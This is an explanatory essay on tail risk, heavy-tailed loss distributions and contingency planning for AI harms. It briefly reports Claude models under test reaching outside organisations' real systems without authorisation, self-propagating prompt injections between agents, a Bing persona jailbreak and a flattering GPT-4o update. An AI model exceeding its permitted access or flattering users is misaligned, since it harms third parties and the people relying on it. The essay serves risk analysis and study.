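# Tail risk and contingency planning for AI harms with no usable upper limit

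## Loss distributions, monitoring and the events outside the plan

Tail risk is the risk of rare losses far larger than the usual ones. The name comes from graphs of how likely losses of each size are, in which the rare, very large ones form a long thin strip at the right-hand end, the tail. Contingency planning means deciding in advance who will act, and with what powers and means, if a given kind of event occurs. Both now come up in debates about artificial intelligence because some of the harms that researchers fear from advanced AI systems, such as help with biological weapons or the failure of a power grid, have few or no precedents, and nobody can say with confidence how large they could become.

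### Frequency, severity and the loss distribution

Frequency is how often a harmful event occurs in a given period. Severity is how much one event costs, in money, lives or another unit. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, take a simple model from insurance that joins the two and apply it to AI. Write N(t) for the number of events up to time t, and Z_i for the cost of the i-th event. The total loss is then

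$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

In the simplest model, events occur independently at a steady average rate (a Poisson process), and the loss from each is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The loss distribution gives the probability of each possible total loss. Its average is the event rate multiplied by the average loss per event.

Suppose a retailer's AI support agent wrongly grants 200 refunds a year, averaging $50 each. The expected loss is $10,000 a year. If the refund amounts follow an exponential distribution, where larger amounts are steadily rarer, the yearly total will usually be within $2,000 of that figure and will exceed $13,300 in only about one year in a thousand. Now suppose the retailer also faces an event that would cost $20 million and happens on average once in 2,000 years. Its expected loss is also $10,000 a year. The two risks look the same in a budget,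 even though the refunds are only a yearly nuisance and the $20 million event would probably put the retailer out of business.

Banking has standard terms for the parts of such a distribution. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the international standards for bank capital, explains them for loans in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005). Expected losses are the average losses from default that a bank can forecast. For one loan, the expected loss is the probability of default, times the amount outstanding, times the share of that amount the bank would not recover. Banks treat expected losses as a cost of doing business and cover them through interest rates and provisions. Unexpected losses are the peaks above the average. Banks know that peaks will come, but not when or how high, and they hold capital against them.

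To size that capital, regulators choose a small probability and calculate the loss that a bank would exceed with only that probability over one year. This loss is the value at risk, and capital has to cover the difference between it and the expected loss. The Basel formula sets the confidence level at 99.9%, which makes the chosen probability 0.1%. At that level, the difference for the retailer's refunds is about $3,300. For the $20 million event alone, the value at risk is zero because the event has only a 0.05% chance of occurring in any year. The current rules, published by the committee's host, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), still treat expected and unexpected losses separately.

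The term "unexpected loss" is slightly misleading, because the model's loss curve includes such losses and only their date and size are unknown. Other losses are missing from the model because its builders assumed them away or did not think of them. The Basel model, for instance, assumes that one common economic factor affects all borrowers and that this factor follows the bell-shaped normal distribution. If that assumption is wrong, the 99.9% figure is a poor guide to the bank's actual risk.

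A bank's worst case is losing its entire credit portfolio in one year, and it can calculate that loss from its own books. The Basel Committee considers such a loss highly unlikely and holding capital against it economically inefficient. An AI developer has no comparable records from which to calculate its worst case. Its systems may harm people who never dealt with the company, through uses it did not foresee, and for some harms nobody can justify an upper limit low enough to hold reserves against.

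### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) drew the classic distinction between risk, where the odds can be measured, and uncertainty, where they cannot. A business that knows the odds and runs enough ventures can treat its losses as a fixed cost, even though it cannot predict any single loss. The error rate of a customer-service chatbot is a risk in this sense because the operator can measure it. If the operator checks a random sample of 10,000 answers and finds 200 wrong, it can budget for an error rate of about 2%.

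AI-assisted terrorism is a case of Knightian uncertainty. People can describe the event, in which an attacker gets from a model the chemical or biological expertise he lacks, but they cannot defensibly estimate its probability. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2024 exercise by RAND, an American research organisation, in which teams of researchers played attackers and planned a biological attack. Access to a language model made little appreciable difference to their plans. This is evidence about those teams and the models of that time, but it does not give a yearly probability of an attack, and models have improved a great deal since.

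RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, which model describes a system, which probabilities to use, or how to value the outcomes. An AI example is an economy in which huge numbers of agents from competing developers buy, negotiate and write code, largely with one another. People would disagree about how a failure there would spread, well before anyone estimates its probability.

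Part of the trouble is that nobody can list every possible outcome. Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those already observed, those someone has imagined, and those nobody has yet thought of. As an example of an imagined event, they cite a 2024 request from the US terrorism insurance programme for insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb carrying radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta. No such bomb has ever gone off, but insurers could still work on an estimate because someone had specified the place, the quantity of explosive and the wind direction.

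The insurance formula cannot be applied to an event that nobody has imagined. One cannot specify the distribution of Z without some idea of what could go wrong, and probability theory requires events that one can describe and tell apart. Medicine shows how much work it takes to produce a usable list of such events. When regulators ask whether a new drug damages the liver, they already know what liver damage is, how to test for it and roughly how badly it harms the patient, so only its probability is in doubt. According to Carpenter and colleagues, that shared vocabulary took more than a century to build.

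Where the list is short, people tend to rely on past events and treat the worst one on record as the worst possible, a habit the writer Nassim Taleb named the Lucretius problem. To counter it, *Dark Speculation* proposes that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate group of underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. This should help with events that people can be prompted to imagine, but it cannot show how many others remain. The mathematics also assumes that the mean cost of a catastrophe is finite, which is false for some power-law distributions.

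### What routine monitoring covers

Most organisations that run AI systems rely on monitoring rather than on scenarios. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed monitoring for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, using three workshops and 87 papers. They define monitoring as any measurement of a system after it enters service, and they identify six things to monitor: whether the system still works as intended, whether it stays available, how people interact with it, whether it resists attack and misuse, whether it complies with the rules, and how it affects society.

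Monitoring works in much the same way in each case. Software records requests, outputs and actions in usage logs, and classifiers, programs that sort text or behaviour into categories, score the entries. The operator works out a baseline, such as the normal share of flagged requests, and sets a threshold above it. When the measured value crosses the threshold, the software alerts a member of staff or blocks the activity automatically. Incident reports from users and outsiders cover some of what the software misses.

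Monitoring works against familiar kinds of misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company, which develops the Claude models, disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operations fell into seven areas of harm, including fraud, surveillance and influence campaigns. Investigators know what a scam looks like, and Anthropic used what it learned from these cases to strengthen its safeguards.

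When a failure is very rare, most of a monitor's alerts can be false even if the monitor is accurate. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of real failures, raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless conversations, and runs over ten million conversations. If one conversation in a hundred contains the failure, the classifier produces 99,000 correct alerts and 9,900 false ones, so about 91% of alerts are real. If the failure occurs only once in the ten million, reviewers face about 10,000 false alerts and at most one real one. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025) lists the resulting alert fatigue among the typical failures of monitoring, and gives the example of rail operators who miss genuine warnings because false ones overwhelm them.

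This also assumes that somebody has built a classifier for the failure in question. Anomaly detection, which flags whatever is statistically unusual, loosens that requirement, but it needs a reliable baseline of normal behaviour. In workshops reported by Rao and colleagues, practitioners doubted whether such baselines existed. One said it was unclear what the plan was once an anomaly had been found. Others observed that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. A harm that affects thousands of people slightly may produce no incident to report.

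Testing before release has a similar gap. Testers of conventional software list the ways a program can fail and write a test for each, but *AI Assurance* (2026) argues that no such list is possible for AI, because its behaviour depends on inputs that the designers did not anticipate. It recommends trying to break the system, running open-ended trials, and checking each new version for unexpected abilities. Developers' safety policies do not always cover what to do when this testing finds a new risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's policy 10% on how it incorporates new risks discovered after release, because the company promised to model certain categories of danger but did not link that promise to risks it had not foreseen.

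### The test-isolation incidents of 2026

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models under test gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations. The models were doing security exercises, without the safeguards of the public versions, on machines that were supposed to have no internet connection but had one because of a misconfiguration. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither Anthropic nor the partner that ran the exercises knew about the connection, and the two victims Anthropic had reached by then had noticed nothing. Anthropic found the first three cases in July, when a disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to search 141,006 old test runs. The fourth, from January, turned up in August among runs that the search had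 missed.

The known damage was limited, so the incidents provide little evidence of how bad an AI accident could be, but they are more informative about planning. An open connection is an ordinary, foreseeable fault, but the whole arrangement assumed there would be none, and no monitoring threshold reflected that assumption. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration itself, and had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. The company has since built monitors that reliably catch this failure in its own tests. The old logs proved more useful than any alarm because staff could later search them for a problem that nobody had thought to look for at the time.

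### The planning question

Building a monitor after the first accident is reasonable if that accident is survivable. For harms that might not be, preparation has to come earlier, but AI Safety Book's *Tail Events and Black Swans* points out that such events are so rare that planners lack the evidence to predict when they will happen or what form they will take. Planners can build the capability to respond, such as the means to halt a system quickly, but they cannot write out the full response in advance. They also don't know how much capability is enough. A bank that knows the size of its portfolio can set its reserve using a loss distribution and a chosen probability. It is unclear what a developer, an insurer or a government should prepare when nobody can state the largest possible loss.

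## Heavy tails, infinite means and harms with no usable upper limit

A loss with no stated maximum can be easy to plan for. The retailer's wrongly granted refunds follow an exponential distribution, which has no upper end, but at 200 refunds a year averaging $50, the retailer would expect one of $1,000 or more about once every 2.4 million years. Planning becomes difficult when the probabilities fall slowly as the losses grow. People describe such losses with words like "unbounded" and "infinite", which can mean any of four things.

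### Four properties that people confuse

A loss X has no upper end if the probability that it exceeds an amount x, written P(X > x), stays above zero however large x becomes. The normal distribution has this property. Suppose a data centre's yearly electricity bill follows a normal distribution with a mean of $100 million and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of $5 million. A bill above $1 trillion then has a positive probability. But the normal distribution has a thin tail, so the chance of a bill above even $150 million is about one in 10^23, and nobody needs to plan for it.

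A loss distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding a given loss falls more slowly than exponentially as that loss grows. Formally, if X is the loss, e^(λx) P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive λ. In *Understanding the Improbable*, a survey of heavy tails in environmental economics, Conte and Kelly (2021) compare the normal distribution with a Pareto law, a heavy-tailed distribution defined below. An event more than three standard deviations above the mean has a probability of 0.13% under the normal distribution and 1.5% under a Pareto law with a tail index of 3. At ten standard deviations, the probability is about one in 10^23 under the normal distribution and about one in a thousand under the Pareto law.

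Infinite variance is a stronger condition than a heavy tail. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and when it is infinite, the usual error bars around an average are no longer valid. The log-normal distribution, where the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, has a heavy tail but a finite mean and variance. For US hurricane damage, however, Conte and Kelly report an estimated tail so heavy that the variance is infinite.

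The last property is an infinite mean. Suppose a fault in an AI agent costs $1,000 a day until a monitor catches it. The monitor has the same chance of catching the fault each day, but that chance is unknown and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The probability that the fault lasts more than n days is then 1/(n+1). Half of such faults end on the first day, but the expected duration is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... days, a sum that grows without limit. The expected cost is therefore infinite, even though every fault eventually ends. Chen and Wang (2024) give a simpler example in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, where 1 divided by a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has an infinite mean.

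For losses, which cannot be negative, an infinite mean implies an infinite variance, an infinite variance implies a heavy tail, and a heavy tail implies no upper limit. None of these implications holds in reverse, so the fact that nobody can name the largest possible AI accident does not show whether the tail is heavy or the mean infinite.

### The Pareto law and the tail index

The Pareto law is the simplest distribution that can have all four properties. If m is the smallest loss and a is the tail index, then for any x above m

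$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{m}{x}\right)^{a}$$

With a tail index of 1, a loss ten times larger is ten times rarer. With an index of 2, it is a hundred times rarer. The mean is

$$E[X] = \frac{a\,m}{a-1} \quad \text{for } a > 1$$

and it is infinite when a is 1 or less. To see why, sort the losses into bands, each covering amounts twice as large as the band before. Moving up one band doubles the size of the losses and multiplies their probability by 2^(-a), so it multiplies their contribution to the mean by 2^(1-a). When a is above 1, the contributions shrink and their sum is finite. When a is 1, every band contributes the same amount, and when a is below 1 each contributes more than the last, so the sum never settles. The same reasoning with squared losses shows that the variance is finite only when a is above 2.

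Real losses seldom follow a Pareto law from the smallest upwards. Analysts usually pick a high threshold u and fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the amount y by which losses exceed it:

$$P(X - u > y \mid X > u) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here β sets the scale, and the shape ξ equals 1/a when the tail is a power law. A shape of zero gives the exponential distribution, and a negative shape gives a distribution with a finite upper limit. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem justifies this formula by showing that, for a large class of distributions, the distribution of the excess over a threshold approaches this form as the threshold rises. An analyst can therefore study the tail without modelling the small losses. But the theorem does not specify how high the threshold must be, and a high threshold leaves few losses to fit.

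Chen and Wang collect tail indices that other researchers have estimated from real losses. The indices include 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear power accidents and about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta. For banks' operational losses, which come from causes such as fraud and system failures, the indices in eight lines of business ranged from 0.7 to 1.2. Six of the eight were below 1, but only two by a statistically significant margin. Infinite-mean models are thus fairly common in the study of disasters, though the data are often also consistent with a finite mean. Applying these models to AI losses would require separate evidence.

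### A firm running AI agents

A hypothetical firm uses AI agents to buy supplies, make payments and change software. It records only incidents that cost at least $1 million, and the costs follow a Pareto law. The table shows how strongly the results depend on the tail index.

| Tail index a | Median incident | Cost exceeded by one incident in a thousand | Mean cost | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
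| 2.5 | $1.3 million | $16 million | $1.7 million | finite |
| 1.5 | $1.6 million | $100 million | $3 million | infinite |
| 1.1 | $1.9 million | $534 million | $11 million | infinite |
| 0.8 | $2.4 million | $5.6 billion | infinite | infinite |

The median incident is similar in all four cases, so the firm would learn little from ordinary experience about which case it is in.

The firm's average loss would not help much either. Suppose the index is 1.1 and the firm has recorded a thousand incidents. There is a 37% chance that none of them exceeds $534 million, in which case the expected average is about $5.1 million, less than half of the true mean. One more incident costing $10 billion would then raise the average by about $10 million. Incidents above $10 billion account for about 40% of the true mean, but only one incident in 25,000 is that large, so a firm with a thousand incidents has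 most likely never seen one.

With an index below 1, the sample average has no fixed value to approach. *Moments of undersampled distributions* (Corral, 2024) distinguishes this case, in which the average grows as data accumulate, from an index between 1 and 2, where the average fluctuates wildly around a finite mean. For the firm with an index of 0.8, the typical average in a long record grows roughly as the fourth root of the number of incidents, so sixteen times as many incidents roughly double it. A manager who plots the average each year might conclude that the agents are becoming more dangerous when nothing about them has changed. For insurers, pooling many independent losses of this kind no longer makes the average loss predictable.

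The firm could try to estimate the index directly. The standard method, the Hill estimator, takes the largest k losses, divides each by the smallest of them, and averages the logarithms of the results to estimate 1/a. The standard error of the estimated index is roughly a divided by the square root of k. With ten large incidents and an estimate of 1.1, it is about 0.35, so the true index could easily be 0.8, which would make the expected loss infinite, or 1.5, which would make it finite. To separate 1.1 from 0.8 with reasonable confidence, the firm would need more than 50 large incidents, even if the Pareto law held exactly.

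Heavy tails also make the worst past incident a poor guide to the next one. Conte and Kelly contrast them with athletics, where a new record in the 100 metres is usually close to the old one. For the firm with an index of 0.8, an incident that breaks the record has an even chance of costing more than 2.4 times the old record. With an index of 1.5, incidents above $100 million cost an average of $300 million, and those above $1 billion an average of $3 billion. Banks call this average beyond a chosen level the expected shortfall, and it is infinite at every level when the index is 1 or less.

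### The finite-world objection

The world contains a finite amount of wealth and a finite number of people, so every real loss has an upper limit and therefore a finite mean. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, make the same argument about wars, where the data seem to have an infinite mean but no war can kill more people than are alive. Chen and Wang also accept that the financial world is finite, but they defend infinite-mean models because these often fit the data better. They warn that bounding such a model can produce varying or even misleading results.

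Sometimes the objection does settle the matter. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands tails and wins $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected winnings, so they are infinite, although few people would pay even $20 to play. If the bank can pay out at most $1.1 trillion (2^40 dollars), the expected winnings drop to $41. Doubling the bank's fortune adds only another dollar, so misjudging the bank's wealth hardly matters.

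The firm with an index of 0.8 is not so lucky. If no incident can cost more than h, and the Pareto law holds below that point, the mean is

$$\frac{a\,m}{1-a}\cdot\frac{(h/m)^{1-a}-1}{1-(m/h)^{a}}$$

The mean depends largely on the choice of cap. It is about $21 million with a cap of $10 billion, $59 million with a cap of $1 trillion, and $155 million with a cap of $100 trillion, which is a little less than the world's yearly output. If the index were 1.5, the mean would be within about 1% of $3 million under all three caps.

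The firm could not work out from its own records which cap is right. Under the $100 trillion cap, incidents above $1 trillion supply 62% of the mean but make up only one incident in 63,000. Economists have met the same difficulty with climate change. Conte and Kelly describe a study of how much the world should pay each year to prevent all warming, given some floor below which consumption could never fall. The answer was 10% of consumption with a floor at 0.5% of current consumption, and 99% with a floor at one ten-millionth of it. Another study found that the maximum possible temperature rise made little difference, but it had assumed that 11°C of warming would reduce output by only 20%. The economist Martin Weitzman thought that warming of 10 to 20°C might destroy the economy altogether.

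The right cap also depends on whose loss one is counting. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, treat a firm's capitalisation as a known limit on its losses. If the firm in the example has $500 million, its expected loss is about $13 million per incident, even with a tail index of 0.8, because others bear any loss beyond $500 million. The firm's shareholders can use that limit, but it doesn't help a government estimate how much harm the firm's agents could do to everyone.

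Some figures are the same whichever of the disputed caps is used. If any loss above the cap counts as equal to the cap, one incident in a thousand costs at least $5.6 billion under all three caps. Chen and Wang therefore recommend methods based on the ranking of losses wherever an infinite mean cannot be ruled out. A figure like the $5.6 billion could guide the size of a reserve, but it cannot replace the expected loss in a comparison of costs and benefits.

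The finite-world objection shows that the firm's mean loss is finite, but not how large it is. World output is a rough limit on financial losses, but no insurer could hold reserves that large. If nobody can justify a much lower cap, the harm is unbounded for planning purposes.

### The shadow mean

Taleb and Cirillo proposed a way to calculate a mean for losses that have a remote upper limit but look, in the data, as if their mean were infinite. They call the result the shadow mean because it is not directly visible in the data. The analyst first chooses a lower limit L and an upper limit H, and converts each loss y into a "dual" value z:

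$$z = L - H\log\left(\frac{H-y}{H-L}\right)$$

This stretches the scale near the upper limit and leaves the rest almost unchanged. With a lower limit of $1 million and an upper limit of $1 trillion, a loss of $1 billion becomes $1.0005 billion, a loss of $500 billion becomes $693 billion, and a loss of $999 billion becomes $6.9 trillion. A loss equal to the upper limit would become infinite. The dual values have no upper end, so the analyst can fit a generalised Pareto distribution to their tail. The analyst then converts the fitted distribution back to the original scale and calculates its mean, which is always finite.

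Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, applied the method to 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. Above a threshold of 200,000 deaths, they estimated a shape parameter of 1.62, which corresponds to a tail index of about 0.62. The shadow mean for epidemics above the threshold was 20.1 million deaths, compared with a plain average of 13.9 million. But the standard error of the shape parameter was 0.52, so a value below 1, which would imply an ordinary finite mean, is well within the margin of error.

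Their earlier study of wars had much more data, covering 565 conflicts since the year 1. After scaling the deaths to today's population, they found a shadow mean of 36.9 million for conflicts above 145,000 deaths, about twice the plain average. When they raised the upper limit on deaths from 7.2 billion to 9 billion, the shadow mean rose only to 40.4 million. That is reassuring for wars, because the world's population is known to within a few per cent, but plausible limits on the cost of an AI incident differ by a factor of thousands.

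The table shows how much this matters for the firm with an index of 0.8. It gives the firm's mean cost per incident under three treatments of the cap. One leaves out losses above the cap, one uses the shadow mean, and one counts losses above the cap as equal to it.

| Cap | Larger losses left out | Shadow mean | Larger losses counted at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $21 million | $25 million | $28 million |
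| $1 trillion | $59 million | $69 million | $75 million |
| $100 trillion | $155 million | $179 million | $195 million |

The treatments differ by about a third at most, while raising the cap from the lowest value to the highest multiplies the mean by about seven. The shadow mean is a reasonable estimate once the limit is known, but calculating it does not help to find the limit.

Corral's more basic objection is that nothing about epidemics justifies that particular conversion formula, and that other formulas keep the same power law for all but the largest events. Corral calculated the mean death toll for epidemics above 200,000 deaths under eleven versions, all with an index of 0.62, and got results from 2.7 million to 29.9 million. Corral also shows that Taleb and Cirillo's conversion piles up probability just below the limit, at epidemics that kill nearly everyone on Earth, although they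 had presented it as a smooth alternative to cutting the distribution off at the limit. That is why it gives a mean of 26.5 million deaths in this comparison, while a plain cut-off gives 18.3 million.

Some of the eleven versions are less believable than others. The lowest mean comes from a curve that starts to fall steeply at around 80 million deaths, although the data put the Black Death at 137.5 million. But the data cannot settle the choice among the versions that put the limit at the world's population, because these differ noticeably only above about a billion deaths, and a record of 72 epidemics has roughly a 1% chance of containing one that large. Five of the eleven versions put the mean below the plain average of the recorded epidemics and six put it above. The main practical claim made for the shadow mean, that the plain average understates the risk, therefore also depends on the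 choice of formula. Corral concludes that calculating such means is pointless and that planners should use other measures of risk. That seems right for epidemics, and more so for AI, which has fewer large events on record and no agreed limit.

### Deaths, political control and the choice of unit

All these calculations assume a unit of loss, and the choice of unit can change the tail. Cirillo and Taleb's paper on epidemics notes that taking logarithms turns a power-law tail into a thin one. If the firm measures incidents in powers of ten above $1 million, as seismologists measure earthquakes by magnitude, then even with a tail index of 0.8 the average incident is 0.54, which corresponds to about $3.5 million, but the firm still has to pay the same dollar losses as before.

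The damage from an event can have a heavier tail than its physical size. Conte and Kelly observe that the most intense hurricane on record beat the previous record for low central pressure by only 1.1%, which suggests that intensity has a thin tail, while hurricane damage has a heavy one. Suppose that the number of accounts an AI agent exposes in a breach follows a Pareto law with an index of 1.6, and that the damage grows with the square of that number because criminals can combine the stolen records. Squaring halves the index to 0.8, which makes the mean damage infinite even though the mean number of exposed accounts is finite. A safety team that counts accounts could therefore report a stable average when the damage has no stable average.

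Lives can also be counted in more than one way. In Cirillo and Taleb's data, the Second World War killed the most people, about 73 million. The Three Kingdoms war in third-century China killed the largest share of the people then alive, and its estimated 38 million deaths would correspond to about 1.35 billion today. Conflicts that killed more than five million people started 93 years apart on average using unadjusted deaths, and 35 years apart using deaths scaled to today's population. Converting deaths into money at a constant rate leaves the tail index unchanged but produces strange totals. At $10 million a life, close to the figures US regulators use, the death of everyone alive would cost more than $80,000 trillion, hundreds of times the world's yearly output. Regulators derive such figures from what people pay to avoid small risks to themselves, and there is little reason to think they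 apply to the loss of a whole population.

Some of the harms feared from AI have no natural unit. Loss of political control, for example, could mean that a ministry cannot overrule its AI systems for a week, that a government goes a year without being able to switch off the systems that run its police, or that a population permanently loses the power to remove its rulers. Most people would rank these outcomes in the same order, but there is no agreed measure of how much worse one is than another. If their yearly probabilities are 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and they score 1, 2 and 3 points, the first outcome accounts for 81% of the expected harm. If they score 1, 1,000 and 1,000,000 instead, the permanent loss accounts for 99% of it. Without an agreed scale, neither the mean nor the tail index has a meaning. The probability of an outcome at least as bad as the second is still meaningful, because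 it is the same under either scoring.

People disagree about which lives to count when estimating the harm from extinction. A yearly extinction probability of one in a million means about 8,000 expected deaths a year among people now alive. Also counting a trillion people who would otherwise have lived later adds a million expected lost lives a year. Better data on accidents would not resolve the disagreement, because it is about how to value the outcome. Disagreement of this kind is one of the marks of deep uncertainty.

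A curve fitted to past deaths cannot provide the probability of extinction. In one version of Corral's calculation, any epidemic whose death toll under the power law would exceed the world's population is counted as killing everyone. About one in 700 epidemics above the 200,000-death threshold then kills everyone on Earth. That figure comes entirely from the fitting rule, since the calculation includes nothing about how a disease spreads or who survives it. An estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI would need an account of how it could happen.

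## Do AI harms have heavy tails?

The argument that AI harms have heavy tails relies on mechanisms by which a small fault could grow into a huge loss, and on loss records, most of which come from other fields. A mechanism can be sound without ever having caused a large loss, and a curve fitted to past losses does not explain what caused them.

### Many users of one model

Accumulation risk is the risk that one cause produces many losses at once. Suppose 10,000 firms use AI agents, and each has a 1% chance per year of a failure that costs $1 million. If the failures are independent, total losses average $100 million a year and exceed $150 million in about one year in a million. Now suppose a tenth of each firm's risk comes from a fault in a model they all use. Each firm still faces a 1% risk and total losses still average $100 million a year, but about once in a thousand years the agents at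 all 10,000 firms fail together, and the firms lose $10 billion.

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate that the model providers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of deployments. The figure comes from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures and is only a rough guide. They also say that nobody systematically tracks the share of agents that depend on these providers.

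Agents also share cloud providers, software tools and laws. Three companies supply about 60% of the cloud computing that agents run on, and a single court ruling could extend the liability of thousands of businesses at once. Model updates can also be a shared cause of harm. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and withdrew it a week later. Even without a fault, a new model that is much better at hacking changes the risk for everyone.

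According to Trout and colleagues, most application developers keep a backup model from another provider, and each provider runs several model families that fail in different ways. A backup helps in an outage, when everyone can see that the main model has stopped, but it helps less when an agent keeps running and produces plausible but wrong results.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) contrasts this kind of accumulation with hurricanes and pandemics, where the trigger comes from outside and the damage rises with the event's intensity, which can be measured. An insurer can estimate hurricane damage from wind speed but has no comparable measurement for a defect in a model.

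Shared failure does not by itself produce a power law. In the example, the worst possible year costs $10 billion. A power law would appear if the groups of users that fail together varied enormously in size. Chen and Wang note that firm sizes follow a power law with an index of about 1. If the number of customers per AI tool does too, and every tool is equally likely to fail, then the number of customers hit by one failure also has an index of about 1, up to the customer count of the largest tool.

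### Harm that spreads or copies itself

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in text that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Researchers have built injections that make an agent pass the same text on to other agents. Suppose the damage from such an outbreak starts at m and doubles every D hours, while the chance that the outbreak is still running halves every H hours. To reach 2^n times the initial damage, it has to survive for nD hours, which has a probability of 2^(-nD/H). The damage X therefore follows a Pareto law:

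$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{m}{x}\right)^{D/H}$$

Exponential growth and a random stopping time are enough to produce a power law. Its tail index is the damage's doubling time divided by the half-life of the outbreak. If the damage doubles every six hours and defenders stop half of all outbreaks within four hours, the index is 1.5 and the mean is finite. If the damage doubles every three hours, the index is 0.75 and the mean is infinite unless the outbreak runs out of victims.

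The model assumes that a large outbreak is no more likely to be stopped in the next hour than a small one. This is pessimistic, because large outbreaks attract more defenders. If somebody can always shut the system down within 24 hours, an outbreak that doubles every three hours can grow at most 256-fold, so the power law does not hold beyond that size.

Trout and colleagues report that self-spreading injections exist only as demonstrations and have caused no major loss. They also describe a milder feedback loop from early 2023, which nobody designed and which caused no catastrophe. Users coaxed Microsoft's Bing chatbot into an "evil" persona and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts in its searches, which made the persona easier to bring out.

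### Adversaries who seek the worst outcome

Unlike accidents, attacks can be aimed where they will do the most damage. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models two types of attacker. Those who want profit cause losses of at most B. Those who want disruption attack the common base that the system depends on and, if they succeed, cause a much larger loss, M. If p is the share of attackers who want disruption multiplied by their chance of success, then the expected shortfall (the average loss in the worst cases) is exactly M at every confidence level of 1 − p or higher.

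If p is 0.2%, M is $50 billion and profit-seekers never cause more than $1 billion of damage, then the worst 0.1% of cases are all $50 billion attacks. A bank could halve its ordinary fraud losses without changing the expected shortfall at that level.

The paper argues that because profit-seekers cause most recorded incidents, the record understates the worst case, and more data of the same kind would not correct this. This is a good reason to distrust a reassuring incident history, but it does not establish a heavy tail, because the size and probability of the catastrophic attack are both assumptions of the model. Many people who want to cause a disaster are unable to, and we can't tell from the record of successful thefts how many could.

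### Perrier's threshold model

Some systems absorb disturbances up to a point and then change abruptly. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) applies this idea to AI. Its model has a randomly fluctuating control parameter α, which might stand for computing power, autonomy or the intensity of attacks. Below a critical value α_c, the system stays near a safe state. Above it, the safe state disappears or becomes unstable, and the system jumps to a new state x̃(α). The loss Y is zero unless the system jumps, in which case Y equals g(x̃(α)), where g converts the new state into damage. Perrier takes g(x) to be x^p and lets x̃ vary as a power of the distance past the threshold, either (α − α_c)^(-m) or (α − α_c)^m. The sign of the exponent determines where the heavy tail comes from.

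With the minus sign, the damage is largest just past the threshold and grows without limit as α approaches the threshold from above. A loss above y then requires α to land within a distance proportional to y^(-1/(mp)) of the threshold. If α has a smooth distribution there, the probability of landing that close is proportional to that distance, so the loss has a tail index of 1/(mp). With m = 1/2 and p = 2, the index is 1 and the mean is infinite, even if α follows a normal distribution. Small random fluctuations do produce heavy-tailed damage in this version, but barely crossing the threshold is also worse than crossing it by a wide margin, which is hard to believe of most accidents.

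With the plus sign, damage grows as the system moves further past the threshold. Perrier's example, a standard form called a fold, behaves this way with m = 1/2. If p is again 2, damage is proportional to the distance past the threshold, so it has the same kind of tail as α. A normally distributed α gives a thin tail. Perrier gets a heavy tail by assuming that α can grow without limit and has a suitable heavy tail, so the heavy tail in damage comes from the one assumed for α.

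The paper's theorem conflates the two versions. It states that as a loss y grows, the corresponding distance past the threshold shrinks to zero, but in the formula that follows, that distance grows. Its main practical claim, that limiting the chance of an extreme loss amounts to limiting the chance of crossing the threshold, holds only for losses so small that every crossing would exceed them.

The model includes no data, and Perrier does not say what α would be in a real system. The model shows that a threshold alone is not enough for a heavy tail. One would also need to know how damage behaves just beyond the threshold, or how widely α varies.

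### The incident-to-usage index

There is little direct evidence about AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* has the best attempt to measure a trend, an index that compares the growth of incidents with the growth of use from 2023 to 2025. The index is modelled on road deaths per mile driven.

The incident side averages four series: press-reported cases in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits over generative AI, and safety disclosures from OpenAI and from Anthropic, such as content reports and banned accounts. The usage side combines user numbers for Gemini and ChatGPT, daily ChatGPT messages, the volume of text models process, and business spending on model access, which counts double. Each series is measured relative to its first available year, usually 2023.

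By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.8 times its 2023 level and the usage index to 19.3 times, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%. Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio after leaving out one or two series at a time, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. But in the only comparison within a single company, the ratio fell by just 12% or so, as OpenAI's moderation actions grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold.

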